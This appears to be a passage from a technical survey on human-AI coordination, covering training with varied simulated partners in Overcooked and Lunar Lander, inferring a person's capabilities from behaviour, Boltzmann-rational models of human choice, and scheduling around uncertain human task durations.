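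The researchers then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with various agents, paying 10 cents for every dish served. People delivered more soups with the FCP agent than with agents trained in self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model of human play, and more than with a version of FCP that had practised only with experts. They also preferred FCP to every alternative, though their preference for it over the agent trained with the human model was barely significant (p = 0.047). That model was trained on about two-thirds as much data per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues had used, so an agent trained with a more accurate one might have done better.

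One participant liked partners who would accept tomatoes and plates, "since I maneuvered slower than them". Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) varies speed only indirectly, through half-trained partners. A half-trained agent can act at every time step, though many of its actions may be pointless, whereas a slow person may know exactly what to do but do it late. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) still uses half-trained partners to vary skill in a pool of 16.

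Training with half-trained partners also doesn't prepare an agent well for someone who can do some jobs but not others. *PopGen* (2026) tests agents with scripted partners that do only part of the work. One partner fetches dishes and serves soup but never handles onions, so its teammate has to put them in the pot. The agent trained with *PopGen*'s more varied pool of partners put in about five onions per game, while a self-play agent put in none.

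Another scripted partner only fills the pot. The self-play agent fetched a dish 22 times per game but never started the pot, so it had no soup to serve. The FCP agent also served none, and even *PopGen*'s agent served less than one soup per game.

### Partners with different aims and habits

The partners in an FCP pool differ in skill, but their training rewards them all for the same thing. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) object that people also have their own preferences, which differences in skill don't capture. They built a kitchen in which players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away. Every partner in the FCP pool learned to make only onion soup, and adding earlier copies of those partners couldn't supply one who was good at making tomato soup. When a person began a tomato soup, the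 FCP agent added onions to the pot and spoiled it.

Their remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, trains agents in pairs. One agent maximises the game score and the other maximises a hidden reward of the form

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ,

where each φ records whether some event has happened, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weights w are drawn at random. A large weight on tomatoes produces a partner that keeps using them even when onions would score more. Because many sets of weights lead to the same behaviour, Yu and colleagues select partners whose event counts differ most from one another. These make up half of a pool of 36, and the other half are partners trained for the ordinary game score. The final agent then practises with the whole pool.

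With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, this agent scored 278 and the FCP agent 16. Two other methods that train with pools scored 20 and 23. Sixty volunteers also played freely with the agents and ranked them by helpfulness, then tried to score as highly as possible. Free play matters because people trying to score may drop their own preferences and follow the AI's lead. The volunteers ranked the new agent highest. When they played for points, it scored about the same as the others in two simple kitchens and higher in Counter Circuit. In a kitchen with several possible orders, it scored 383 and FCP 317. Training for unusual preferences also barely lowered its score with ordinary ones. When people chose onions in the tomato kitchen, it scored 340 and FCP 344.

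Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed human policy, some hidden reward would produce it. The method can therefore represent very odd behaviour, but a hidden reward can't show whether a person is unable or unwilling to do something. In practice, the designer also has to list the events people might care about, and the pool won't include preferences about anything missing from the list.

Partners with the same skill and aims can still have different habits. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, look for such partners by training each new one to score well with a copy of itself but badly with the partners already trained. At first, some of the new partners made a pointless move, such as putting a plate in an odd place, to find out whether they were playing with a copy, and sabotaged the game if they weren't. The researchers stopped this by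 sometimes replacing the earlier partner with a copy partway through a game, so that sabotage also lowered the new partner's score with its copy.

In Sarkar and colleagues' study with 25 people, the resulting agent averaged 3.68 in Coordination Ring, compared with 2.08 for a self-play agent and 3.25 for an expert human partner. When they compared the participants' play with the conventions in the pool, they found that 20 people mostly followed the convention that ordinary self-play had found, three mostly followed a second and two a third. Nobody kept to a single convention throughout, so an agent that knew only the most common one would have suited most people most of the time but failed with little warning when they departed from it.

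### Partners with human delays and limited perception

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) deliberately make partners slow, which none of the pools above do. They take the partners' limits from research on human physiology. They use a version of the video game Lunar Lander in which two players must land a spacecraft between two flags. One player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone.

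Each simulated partner typically sees the craft 80 to 110 milliseconds late, and its commands take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to reach the thrusters. The thrusters therefore respond to where the craft was about 140 to 190 milliseconds earlier. After each action, the partner can't start another for about 120 to 150 milliseconds, called the refractory period. Each press of a control lasts at least 80 milliseconds.

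Typical delays differ between partners, and each partner's delays also vary from one action to the next. Simmons and colleagues draw the delays from an ex-Gaussian distribution, which adds an exponentially distributed delay to one that follows a bell curve. This produces a tail of slow responses like those people produce when their attention lapses.

The partners also miss small changes. Weber's law holds that the smallest change a person can notice is a constant proportion of the original magnitude. The researchers give each partner a threshold of 7 to 11 percent for speed and 4.5 to 8 percent for angle. For example, if a partner with a 10 percent threshold last registered a speed of 0.5, it acts as if the speed were still 0.5 until the speed has changed by at least 0.05. The partner eventually notices a slow drift because it always compares the current speed with the last one it registered.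 At very low speeds, a strict percentage would make partners implausibly sensitive, so the researchers set a minimum noticeable change. A single random number fixes both thresholds, so a partner who is good at judging speed is also good at judging angles.

The partners then learn to fly as well as they can within these limits. They still react late after they finish training, whereas an FCP partner may be bad because its training stopped early.

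To check whether the limits made agents play more like people, Simmons and colleagues had 20 people from their department and its circle play alone, then compared them with 45 constrained and 45 unconstrained agents. They measured 22 features of each player's behaviour and combined them into an energy distance,

2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where X and X′ are two players picked at random from one group, Y and Y′ are two from the other, and E means the average. The formula takes the typical difference between the groups and subtracts the differences within each, so that a varied group doesn't seem far from another just because its members are far apart. People were at a distance of 4.12 from the constrained agents and 7.41 from the unconstrained ones. Two random halves of the human group were about 1.19 apart, so even the constrained agents were still easy to tell from people.

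| Average behaviour | People | Constrained agents | Unconstrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Time taken to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Score | 77 | 109 | 286 |

The constraints were most effective at making the agents' rhythm of play more human, bringing their side-thruster presses close to human length. But the constrained agents corrected tilts slightly faster than the unconstrained ones, and in less than half the time people took. Perhaps the constrained agents had learned to anticipate tilts, as an agent with a known delay can, while people new to the game also needed time to decide what to do.

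The constrained agents also varied much less than people. Their scores had a standard deviation of 50, compared with 211 for the human players, some of whom usually landed while others hardly ever did. An agent that trains with the constrained agents therefore practises with something closer to a typical beginner than to the full range of people.

Simmons and colleagues next trained agents to control the main engine while one of the 45 constrained partners controlled the side thrusters. For comparison, they trained other agents with an FCP pool, with a population of unconstrained agents, and jointly with a single partner. They changed FCP's usual skill levels because an untrained partner crashed the craft so reliably that the agent learned nothing. They instead filled the pool with partners taken a third and two-thirds of the way through their improvement, along with fully trained ones. They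 tested every agent with new partners from all four families.

Agents trained with constrained partners averaged 203.4 with new constrained partners and 266.6 with partners from the other three families. Averages fell from 280.1 with FCP partners to 232.6 with others for FCP agents, and from 277.9 to 242.9 for population-trained agents. The researchers conclude that only the agents trained with constrained partners perform no worse when the source of partners changes.

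The rise from 203.4 to 266.6 is hard to interpret, however, because constrained partners were the hardest for every agent. An agent that had trained with them then faced only easier partners, while the other agents faced the hardest. If we leave out the constrained partners, the reported averages imply that the FCP agents fell by about 23 points instead of 48, and the population-trained agents by about 10 instead of 35. Performance still depends somewhat on the training pool, but much of the contrast between the agents disappears.

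A fairer comparison uses partners from families that neither agent trained with. With these partners, the new agents scored 4.0 points more than FCP and 4.5 less than population training, but both differences could be due to chance. They beat joint training by 27.5 points. With constrained partners, they beat FCP by 20.8 points, but they had practised with that kind of partner, and their lead over population training could again be due to chance. Practice with slow partners therefore does not seem to make an agent worse with quick ones, and it may help a little with slow ones.

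It is not yet known whether it helps with people. In October 2026, Simmons and colleagues were planning a study in which 100 people would play with all four kinds of agent. The study would also test whether scores with artificial partners predict scores with people. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Newer ways to vary the practice

A policy that suits many partners may score lower with the best ones than a more specialized policy would. In Kang and colleagues' Overcooked tests, self-play agents in Forced Coordination scored 200 with their own copies and 10 with agents from other training runs. FCP agents scored 128 and 140 in the same two pairings. Self-play would be the better choice for two experts who had trained together, but FCP would be better for a person who has just joined.

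Kang and colleagues reduce this drawback by using partners that learn to do the task while avoiding a randomly chosen situation, such as standing in a particular spot. These partners take detours but still do the task competently, like a person who avoids squeezing past the oven. In Forced Coordination, the resulting agent scored 193 with copies of itself and 160 with agents from other training runs. In tests with 40 people, it also scored higher than the competing agents in all five kitchens.

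Language models can now do without a pool of training partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the rules of Overcooked V2, a newer version of the game, and asked them to write programs that would play well with strangers. The models could test their programs only in self-play. In one kitchen, programs from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra averaged 191 with each other, while FCP agents from separate runs averaged 1. Programs written by language models scored best in all six kitchens. But both players were competent programs that could act at every step, so the tests didn't measure how the programs would cope with someone who is slow or can't do part of the job.

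Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that almost all of the more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with strangers train and test in the same kitchens. A household robot would meet new people in new kitchens. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a pool of partners across many computer-generated kitchens and, as in FCP, keep early, middle and late copies of each. They then train the final agent with this pool in similarly varied kitchens. The agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates what its partner will do.

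In a study with 73 people, this agent scored higher than FCP and four other methods in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas FCP had trained in both. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

Zhang and colleagues could infer a partner's skill level from the agent's internal state, although nobody had explicitly trained the agent to estimate it. Practice with varied partners can therefore give an agent an implicit model of the individual. This model is spread across the activity of a neural network, and a planner can't directly read from it whether, for example, this person can lift the next box.

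## Estimating what a particular person can do

If an AI stores each of a person's abilities as a separate entry, a planner can use that information more easily. A household robot with an entry for "can lift heavy boxes" can use it when planning the laundry, the shopping or a house move, and the person can check and correct the entry. Tisnikar and colleagues use entries like this in their method, which needs no pool of simulated partners because the AI learns about each person from the tasks they do together with it.

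### From one task to the next

The method is called Capability Estimation via Contextual Models (CE-CM). In its household test, a robot and a simulated person tidy a flat with five rooms, cleaning and putting away a plate, a bowl, a toothbrush and a blanket. The person's capability vector, the string of ones and zeros introduced earlier, has 20 digits. They record, for example, whether the person can enter the study or pick things up in the kitchen. The robot can do everything itself and knows both the goal and what each action costs. After each task, it goes through six steps:

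1. It draws 500 candidate vectors at random, giving each capability an 80 percent chance of being present.
2. For each candidate, a planner works out how the pair would have done the task if the person had exactly those capabilities.
3. The robot compares each simulated run with what actually happened.
4. It keeps the candidates whose runs came close enough and adds them to those it kept after earlier tasks.
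5. For each capability, it calculates the share of the kept candidates that include it. If the share is above half, the robot treats the person as able.
6. It plans the next task for both of them but carries out only its own part.

If 40 candidates survive and 36 of them cannot pick things up in the study, the share that can is 10 percent, so the robot plans to do the fetching there itself. Statisticians call this approach approximate Bayesian computation. Bayes' rule needs the probability of the observed behaviour under each candidate, which is too hard to calculate here, so the method only checks whether a simulation came close to that behaviour.

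The 500 candidates will rarely include the right vector. One of the simulated people could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom, and so lacked at least six capabilities for picking things up or putting them down. A random candidate lacks all six about once in 16,000 draws. The estimate can still be right because each candidate close to the right vector has some correct digits, and the average combines them.

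Averaging each digit separately also loses information. Suppose the evidence shows that a person either can't enter the kitchen or can't pick up a plate, and in 60 percent of the remaining candidates the problem is the plate. The robot concludes that the person can enter the kitchen but can't pick up a plate, although there is a 40 percent chance that the reverse is true. The cut-off at one half also turns a 51 percent chance into a yes, which would have been a mistake in the earlier game, where the threshold was 57 percent.

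### Simulated households and real players

Tisnikar and colleagues compared CE-CM with two simpler robots. The optimistic one assumed that the person could do everything and never updated that assumption. The pessimistic one assumed that the person could do only what it had seen them do. The researchers measured error as the share of digits that a robot got wrong.

Over five tasks, CE-CM's error fell almost to zero, both for the person limited to the kitchen and bathroom and for a more able person who could do everything except put things down in the bedroom or living room. The pessimistic robot learned more slowly. At first, the simulated people corrected about 75 percent of the CE-CM robot's actions. By the end, the more able person corrected fewer than 30 percent and the less able person fewer than 5 percent. Some of the remaining corrections were only about the order of the work.

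The conditions were favourable because the simulated person knew what both they and the robot could do, planned with the same costs as the robot, and overruled the robot whenever it departed from their plan. The person therefore usually had a good reason for leaving a plate for the robot.

The researchers also tried a version of Overcooked with ten capabilities, in which many plans are about equally good. With simulated partners, CE-CM misjudged about two of the ten capabilities after five tasks. It assigned its partner fewer jobs the partner couldn't do, but two of the three kinds of partner corrected it about as often as before. CE-CM had learned roughly what its partners could do, but it couldn't infer from that which of the possible plans they would follow.

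Fifteen people then played 15 games each, giving 225 recordings. The researchers limited what players could do by disabling certain actions, which were listed on the screen. An assistant with a fixed policy displayed its next action in advance, and the player could overrule it. After the games, the researchers used the recordings to estimate what each player could do.

Basic CE-CM did badly because people seldom followed the single plan the planner produced, even when the candidate vector was right. It typically kept fewer than 10 candidates per task, so it had little to learn from. An extended version, CE-CM-Div, generates up to 50 different plans for each candidate and keeps the candidate if any plan comes close to what the person did. After five tasks it had kept between 120 and 175 candidates, and its error was much lower.

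| What the player couldn't do | CE-CM error | CE-CM-Div error | Error if we assume the player can do everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.20 or 0.40 |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The last column is our calculation, because the researchers didn't test an optimistic robot on the human recordings. Someone who can't handle lettuce, onions or tomatoes lacks three of the ten capabilities, so rating them fully able gets three digits wrong. The same is true of someone who can't handle two plates or deliver. For the players who couldn't cut or deliver, the figure depends on whether the two digits for using knives were also zero.

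Allowing for different plans therefore greatly reduced CE-CM's error, but only to about the level of assuming that everyone can do everything. The two estimates may still differ in usefulness, because the optimistic assumption misses every limit, while CE-CM-Div may find some real limits and infer others that don't exist. The error measure counts both mistakes equally, although a missed limit leads the robot to assign a job the person can't do, and a false limit leads it to withhold one they can.

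More variety in the plans wouldn't necessarily help. A fully able pair can do whatever a less able pair can by leaving some abilities unused. If the planner listed every possible plan, the candidate with full ability would match every recording, and no behaviour would count as evidence of a limit. CE-CM-Div keeps a candidate whether one or all 50 of its plans fit, whereas Bayes' rule would favour the candidate that made the observed behaviour more likely. In the researchers' own tests, a moderate amount of variety worked best.

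CE-CM can also recover when a partner changes. In one simulation, the partner's limits switched after five tasks, and the error eventually fell back to about 0.1. But the method keeps its old candidates and gives them the same weight as new ones, so if someone's shoulder heals, the estimate may stay out of date until new evidence outweighs the old.

### Learning from how others compensate

A robot can also learn about a partner before working with it, by watching it work with another partner. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated robots and no human participants. In each test, two robots carry a rod or a beam, and one has a hidden fault, such as a joint that turns slowly or has a limited range. A third robot watches up to eight demonstrations, then replaces the healthy robot on a new task where obstacles block the direct route.

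A joint that never bends past a certain angle may be stuck, or the task may not have required it to bend further. Ye and colleagues address this partly by also observing the healthy robot. When two robots hold a beam and one can't move its end in some direction, the other has to compensate. Their method calculates how probable both robots' actions would be under each possible fault and gives more weight to the faults that predict those actions better. After eight demonstrations with a pair of fixed arms, the method got 1.9 percent of the digits wrong, compared with 4.3 percent when it used only the faulty robot's actions.

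The helper then used the estimate to plan its route around the obstacles. The table gives the share of new tasks that it completed.

| What the helper knew about the fault | Rod | Fixed arms | Mobile arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 0% | 26% |
| CE-CM-Div's estimate | 56% | 44% | 37% |
| Ye and colleagues' estimate | 93% | 85% | 63% |
| The true fault | 96% | 89% | 70% |

A helper that only imitated the demonstrations failed every new task. This supports explicitly estimating what the person can do, because the fault carried over to the new task but the demonstrated movements didn't. CE-CM-Div's low scores are weaker evidence, because it was designed for broad actions such as "chop" and "deliver", not for joint angles.

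The test was also easier than it would be with people, because the simulated robots chose their actions using the same model of behaviour that the helper used to interpret them. If one of two removal workers always takes the lighter end, an observer might reasonably suspect a bad back, but the pair may just be used to their places.

### Matching people to known types

An AI doesn't need a list of a person's capabilities if it has met similar people before. It compares the newcomer with a set of known players and treats the newcomer like the closest match, or type. Researchers have tried this in Team Space Fortress, a game in which two players attack a fortress whose shield opens only when it fires. One player, the bait, flies close to draw fire, and the other, the shooter, hits the fortress from behind. In *Individual adaptation in teamwork*, Li, Hughes and colleagues had people swap partners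 and found that better individuals didn't necessarily make a better team.

Li, Ni and colleagues, in *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, built a library of 13 artificial baits and 11 artificial shooters and recorded how well they did together. To identify a person's type, the agent takes their last T actions and scores each known policy π in the same role by

(1/T) × [ln π(a₁|s₁) + ln π(a₂|s₂) + … + ln π(a_T|s_T)],

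where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy would take action a in situation s. This is the measure Carroll and colleagues used to test partner models, with the sign reversed. The agent picks the policy with the highest score and looks up which partner did best with it. Because it uses only recent actions, it can follow someone who changes their style of play, but it throws away everything it learned earlier.

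When people played shooter with fixed artificial baits, their similarity to the bait's ideal partner explained 70 percent of the variation in team scores. In a second experiment, an adaptive bait that chose a new policy before each one-minute game scored 42.3 percent higher than a bait that switched policies at random. In games 6 to 8, it also scored higher than a bait that kept one randomly chosen policy. But people learned to play with the fixed partner and caught up, so the adaptive bait's lead over games 6 to 15 as a whole could have been due to chance.

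An agent that switches at random is a weak baseline. Li and colleagues give scores for seven of the baits with seven of the shooters, which we can use to estimate how much it helps to know the shooter's type. Always using the best all-round bait would destroy 5.86 fortresses a minute on average. Choosing the best bait for each shooter would raise that to 6.04, a gain of 3 percent. With these partners, the agent would gain much more from having one good policy than from knowing whom it was playing with, though people may differ in ways the library doesn't cover.

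The adaptive shooter didn't do significantly better than either alternative. It classified most human baits as the same type, so it used the same policy about 90 percent of the time. Either people play bait in much the same way, or the library didn't cover the differences between them.

A type also combines ability, skill and preference in one policy. If a player never flies along one edge of the fortress, the matching type won't either, but the agent can't tell from the type whether the player can't steer there or prefers the other side.

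### Unable or unwilling?

To infer ability from behaviour, an AI has to assume something about what an able person would have done. In the earlier example, someone walks past three heavy boxes and leaves them for the robot. Suppose that 20 percent of people can't lift such a box, and that they always leave it. Someone who can lift it leaves it with probability q, independently each time. After n boxes, Bayes' rule gives

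P(unable) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8qⁿ).

If able people leave a box 30 percent of the time, P(unable) after the person has left three boxes is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027), or 0.90. If able people leave a box 90 percent of the time, P(unable) after the same three boxes is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.729), or only 0.26, and the robot would have to watch the person leave about 34 boxes before it reached 0.90.

The word "independently" also matters, because someone who decided on the first day that robots should carry boxes hasn't made three separate decisions. Suppose that 30 percent of able people have decided this and always leave boxes, while the other 70 percent always lift them. Able people still leave 30 percent of boxes on average, but P(unable) is now 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 0.45, and stays there however many more boxes the person leaves.

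Seeing a person succeed is much more informative than seeing them refuse. Lifting a box once proves that they can lift it, but no number of refusals proves that they can't. The pessimistic robot in the household test relied on this asymmetry. It never credited the person with an ability they lacked, but it had to wait for them to demonstrate each one they had.

Skill is a matter of degree, so one success doesn't settle it, and the difficulty of the task determines how much the robot can learn. Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy*, use the formula

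P(success) = Φ((θ − d) / ε),

where θ is the person's skill, d is the difficulty of the task, and ε sets how much luck matters. Suppose a strong person gets a heavy box upstairs 80 percent of the time and a light one 99 percent of the time, while a weaker person manages 20 and 90 percent. If the two are equally common, one success with the heavy box raises the chance that the person is strong from 50 to 80 percent. One success with the light box raises it only to 52 percent, but a failure with the light box lowers it to 9 percent.

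People seem to use a person's result on one task to estimate how they will do on others. Mercier and colleagues told 224 participants whether someone had answered one arithmetic question correctly, then had them predict that person's results on 14 others. The average predictions explained 74 percent of the variation in the actual success rates. In a second study, participants also learned whether the person had been given 20 or 40 seconds. A correct answer within the shorter limit should be better evidence of skill, but participants didn't seem to take the limit into account.

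### Boltzmann rationality

The box calculation needs a value for q, which many researchers would get from Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the probability that a person takes action a is

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / [exp(βR(a₁)) + exp(βR(a₂)) + …],

where R(a) is how much the person values the action and the sum runs over all the actions open to them. When β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, they pick the best action more and more reliably. For someone who can either lift a box or leave it, the formula becomes

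q = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)),

where Δ is the value of lifting minus the value of leaving, as the person sees it.

Choices here depend only on the product of β and Δ, so a careless person (low β) with a lot at stake (large Δ) behaves just like a careful person with little at stake. This is why β can't be estimated from choices alone and needs a known reward to calibrate it, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes.

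Suppose the robot assumes that lifting is worth 1 point more than leaving and that β is 0.85, which gives a q of 30 percent. The table shows how much P(unable) after three boxes would change if an able person differed from these assumptions.

| What the able person is like | β | Δ | Boxes left | P(unable) after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the robot assumes | 0.85 | 1 | 30% | 0.90 |
| Chooses less reliably | 0.1 | 1 | 48% | 0.70 |
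| Believes the robot will do it better | 0.85 | −1 | 70% | 0.42 |
| Dislikes carrying, at a cost of 3.5 points | 0.85 | −2.5 | 89% | 0.26 |

A low β is the weakest of these explanations. Even someone who chose at random would lift half the boxes, so P(unable) after three refusals would be at least 0.67 as long as lifting was the better choice. Someone who can lift the box but nearly always leaves it must have a reason, such as a preference or belief that the robot hasn't considered.

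Designers can easily overlook a person's beliefs. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants explained why someone had gone to one doughnut shop instead of another. Some wrote that the person preferred it, and others that the person didn't know the other shop was open or wrongly thought a noodle shop was open. Similarly, a teammate may leave a box because they think it is full of glass.

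Researchers have tried to improve the model by adjusting β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fits β to the individual and recovers it accurately for simulated people whose choices follow the model. When the default β was too low, the estimated rewards were less accurate, but the behaviour based on them was about as good. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) studies people comparing a language model's answers, and varies β with how reliable each judgement is likely to be. A robot could likewise assume a lower β late in a shift.

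Neither adjustment helps with a person who departs from the best choice in the same way every time. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone with three routes to work who takes route A for four days, although route B is shorter. A Boltzmann-rational model that is given the person's values still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent. The three boxes raise the same problem, so P(unable) fell from 0.90 to 0.45 once able people's choices were consistent.

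Laidlaw and Dragan apply the formula to whole policies, giving each policy π a probability proportional to exp(βJ(π)), where J(π) is the policy's average reward. Someone who has taken route A for four days probably has a policy of taking route A, so the model predicts route A again. In Overcooked, this model predicted real players far better than ordinary Boltzmann rationality did, and about as well as a program trained on many recordings of people. It adapted within a single game of less than three minutes. But it requires a known reward and assumes that people are fairly close to the best policy, so its predictions could still be wrong for someone who strongly dislikes carrying.

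An AI that uses the wrong model of a person's mistakes can misjudge what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that, in simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed estimates of what people wanted far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead goes for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further off. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that they like the nearby reward almost as much as the better one.

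Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observing behaviour is not enough, in general, to separate what a person wants from how well they pursue it. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. Even if an AI knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, it could pair any reward function with some planner that would produce that behaviour. The same behaviour would fit a person who wants what they pursue and is good at getting it, one who wants the exact opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it, or one who wants nothing and acts by rote.

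Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these odd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs assumptions about people that it can't get from watching them. Their proof concerns preferences. Capabilities are somewhat easier to infer, since a person who lifts a box has shown that they can. But when a person keeps leaving boxes where they are, the AI has to assume something about what they want before it can infer anything about what they can do.

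### Telling the explanations apart

The robot can account for uncertainty about what able people would do. Suppose it assumes that half of able people are willing and leave 30 percent of boxes, while the other half are reluctant and leave 90 percent. After the person leaves three boxes, it assigns a 40 percent probability that they are unable, 58 percent that they are able but reluctant, and 2 percent that they are able and willing. If it had assumed that every able person was willing, it would have put the probability that the person is unable at 90 percent. Ye and colleagues similarly average over several values for how reliably their robots choose.

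A model that covers both capability and preference also has to combine them. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) does this by removing the options a person can't do and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. If someone would choose carrying 50 percent of the time, dusting 30 and washing up 20, but can't carry, the predicted split is 60 percent dusting and 40 percent washing up. CE-CM doesn't yet estimate preferences, but Tisnikar and colleagues name doing so as a promising next step.

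Watching a person do a second task, such as dusting the top shelf, can help a robot choose between explanations that fit their behavior on the first task equally well. Suppose people who can't lift a box dust the top shelf only 5 percent of the time, and everyone else dusts it 80 percent of the time. If the person dusts it, the chance that they can't lift boxes falls from 40 percent to 4 percent. If they don't, the chance rises to 76 percent. The robot can draw either conclusion only if its model connects the two tasks, for instance through one entry for raising the arms that affects both, rather than unrelated entries for boxes and shelves.

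The robot can also ask, but a question is worth the interruption only if the answer could change what the robot does. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests whether language models can tell when a question is worth asking. In one case, a group is choosing a flat, and one of their preferences is unclear. If one flat is acceptable either way, the model should choose it. If no flat meets both the budget and the limit on commuting time, learning more about what people like won't help, so the model should propose changing one of the requirements.

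The same distinction matters when the robot asks about the box. "Would you rather I carried these?" is a question about preference, and someone with a bad shoulder and someone who dislikes carrying would both say yes. If the plan depends on the person lifting a box, the robot should ask whether they can. Their answer may be wrong, and some people would rather not discuss a bad back with a robot, so the robot should treat the answer as strong evidence but not proof.

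The remaining option is to test the person, and the robot can choose a test that does little harm if it fails. It could leave a light box first, or wait until its own arms are full and see whether the person clears the hall. Suppose any able person, reluctant or not, would then lift the box 80 percent of the time. Lifting it would show that the person is able, while not lifting it would raise the chance that they are unable from 40 percent to 77 percent.

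Whether it is worth testing a person's ability depends on how long the robot and the person will work together. Suppose, as in the earlier game, the robot gets 8 points if it relies on the person and they can lift the box, 1 if they can't, and a guaranteed 5 if it works alone. If the robot estimates a 55 percent chance that the person can lift the box, it should do a single chore alone. But if there are two chores and the first attempt reveals whether the person is able, trying once is worth 11.5 points on average, compared with 10 for working alone both times.

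A robot that treats the three refusals as independent estimates only a 10 percent chance that the person is able. By the same calculation, a test is worthwhile only if more than 12 chores remain. This overconfidence makes the robot less likely to run the test that could correct its estimate.

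## Planning around how long a particular person takes

A robot needs to know how long a person will take to do a job, as well as whether they can do it, because much of its own work has to fit around theirs. Human-aware planning therefore schedules the person and the robot together. The planner controls only the robot, so the person's half of the schedule is a forecast of what they will do and when they will finish.

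*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 196 people each worked with simulated robots on a screen. Together, the person and the robot had to visit five or six places as quickly as possible, and some places needed both of them at once. The robot calculated the fastest division of the work, then watched where the person went. If the person headed somewhere unexpected, the robot replanned the remaining work around that choice.

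A robot that recalculated only when the person arrived finished about half a second sooner than one that kept to its first plan as long as it could. Predicting the destination from the person's movement saved about another half second, even though the prediction was wrong 27 percent of the time. People also preferred the predictive robot.

But the experiment removed differences in pace. The person's figure moved at the same speed as the robot, and the clock stopped while the person chose where to go next. On an assembly line, people work at different speeds and the clock keeps running while they think.

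### Schedules that work however long the person takes

Planners often represent a schedule as a simple temporal network, a set of events with minimum and maximum times allowed between them. If every worker is a machine with a known speed, the planner can choose a time for each event and check these times against the limits. Vidal and Fargier (1997), in *Contingent durations in temporal CSPs*, added durations that the planner doesn't control, such as how long a person takes. A schedule that meets every limit when planned may then fail if the person takes more or less time than expected. They therefore asked whether a network is controllable, meaning that the planner can meet its limits even though it can't choose these durations.

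Suppose a robot needs 15 seconds to fetch a part and must arrive within 5 seconds after a person finishes a step. Arriving before they finish would put it in their way, and arriving later would keep them waiting too long. The person takes between 20 and 60 seconds and gives no sign that they are about to finish. To be on time for a 60-second attempt, the robot must start no earlier than 45 seconds in, but for a 20-second attempt it must start by 10 seconds, so no start time works for both. Watching the person doesn't help, because at 10 seconds the robot can't yet tell a fast attempt from a slow one.

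Now suppose the robot knows that this particular person takes between 28 and 32 seconds. If it starts at 17 seconds, it arrives at 32 seconds, between 0 and 4 seconds after the person finishes.

More generally, let the person take between L and U seconds, let the fetch take F seconds, and let W be the longest permitted wait. A robot that starts at time s arrives at s + F, so it needs

U ≤ s + F ≤ L + W.

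A fixed start time works only if the range of the person's durations is no wider than the permitted wait (U − L ≤ W). L + W must also be at least F, or the robot would have to leave before the person began. The person's average speed doesn't affect the first condition, so a slow person who takes 56 to 60 seconds is easier to plan around than a quick one who takes 20 to 26 seconds.

Even when a person's total time on a task is unpredictable, a robot can time its arrival using a cue that comes a predictable time before they finish. Suppose the person takes anywhere from 20 to 60 seconds but always turns the workpiece over 12 to 16 seconds before finishing. A robot that needs 15 seconds to reach them can set off one second after seeing this and arrive 0 to 4 seconds after they finish. The cue also has to come at least 10 seconds before the end, or the robot will be more than 5 seconds late.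 In a packing task in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the operator chooses the order of the work and presses a button when starting each operation. This button press could serve as the cue if the operation takes a predictable time.

*Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited* defines three kinds of controllability, which correspond to different versions of the fetch:

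- A network is weakly controllable if the planner could always find a suitable schedule when told every duration in advance. The 20-to-60-second fetch without a cue meets only this condition.
- It is dynamically controllable if the robot can always succeed by deciding as it goes along, using only what has already happened. Adding the cue makes the 20-to-60-second fetch dynamically controllable.
- It is strongly controllable if one fixed set of start times works for every possible duration, as it does for the person who takes 28 to 32 seconds.

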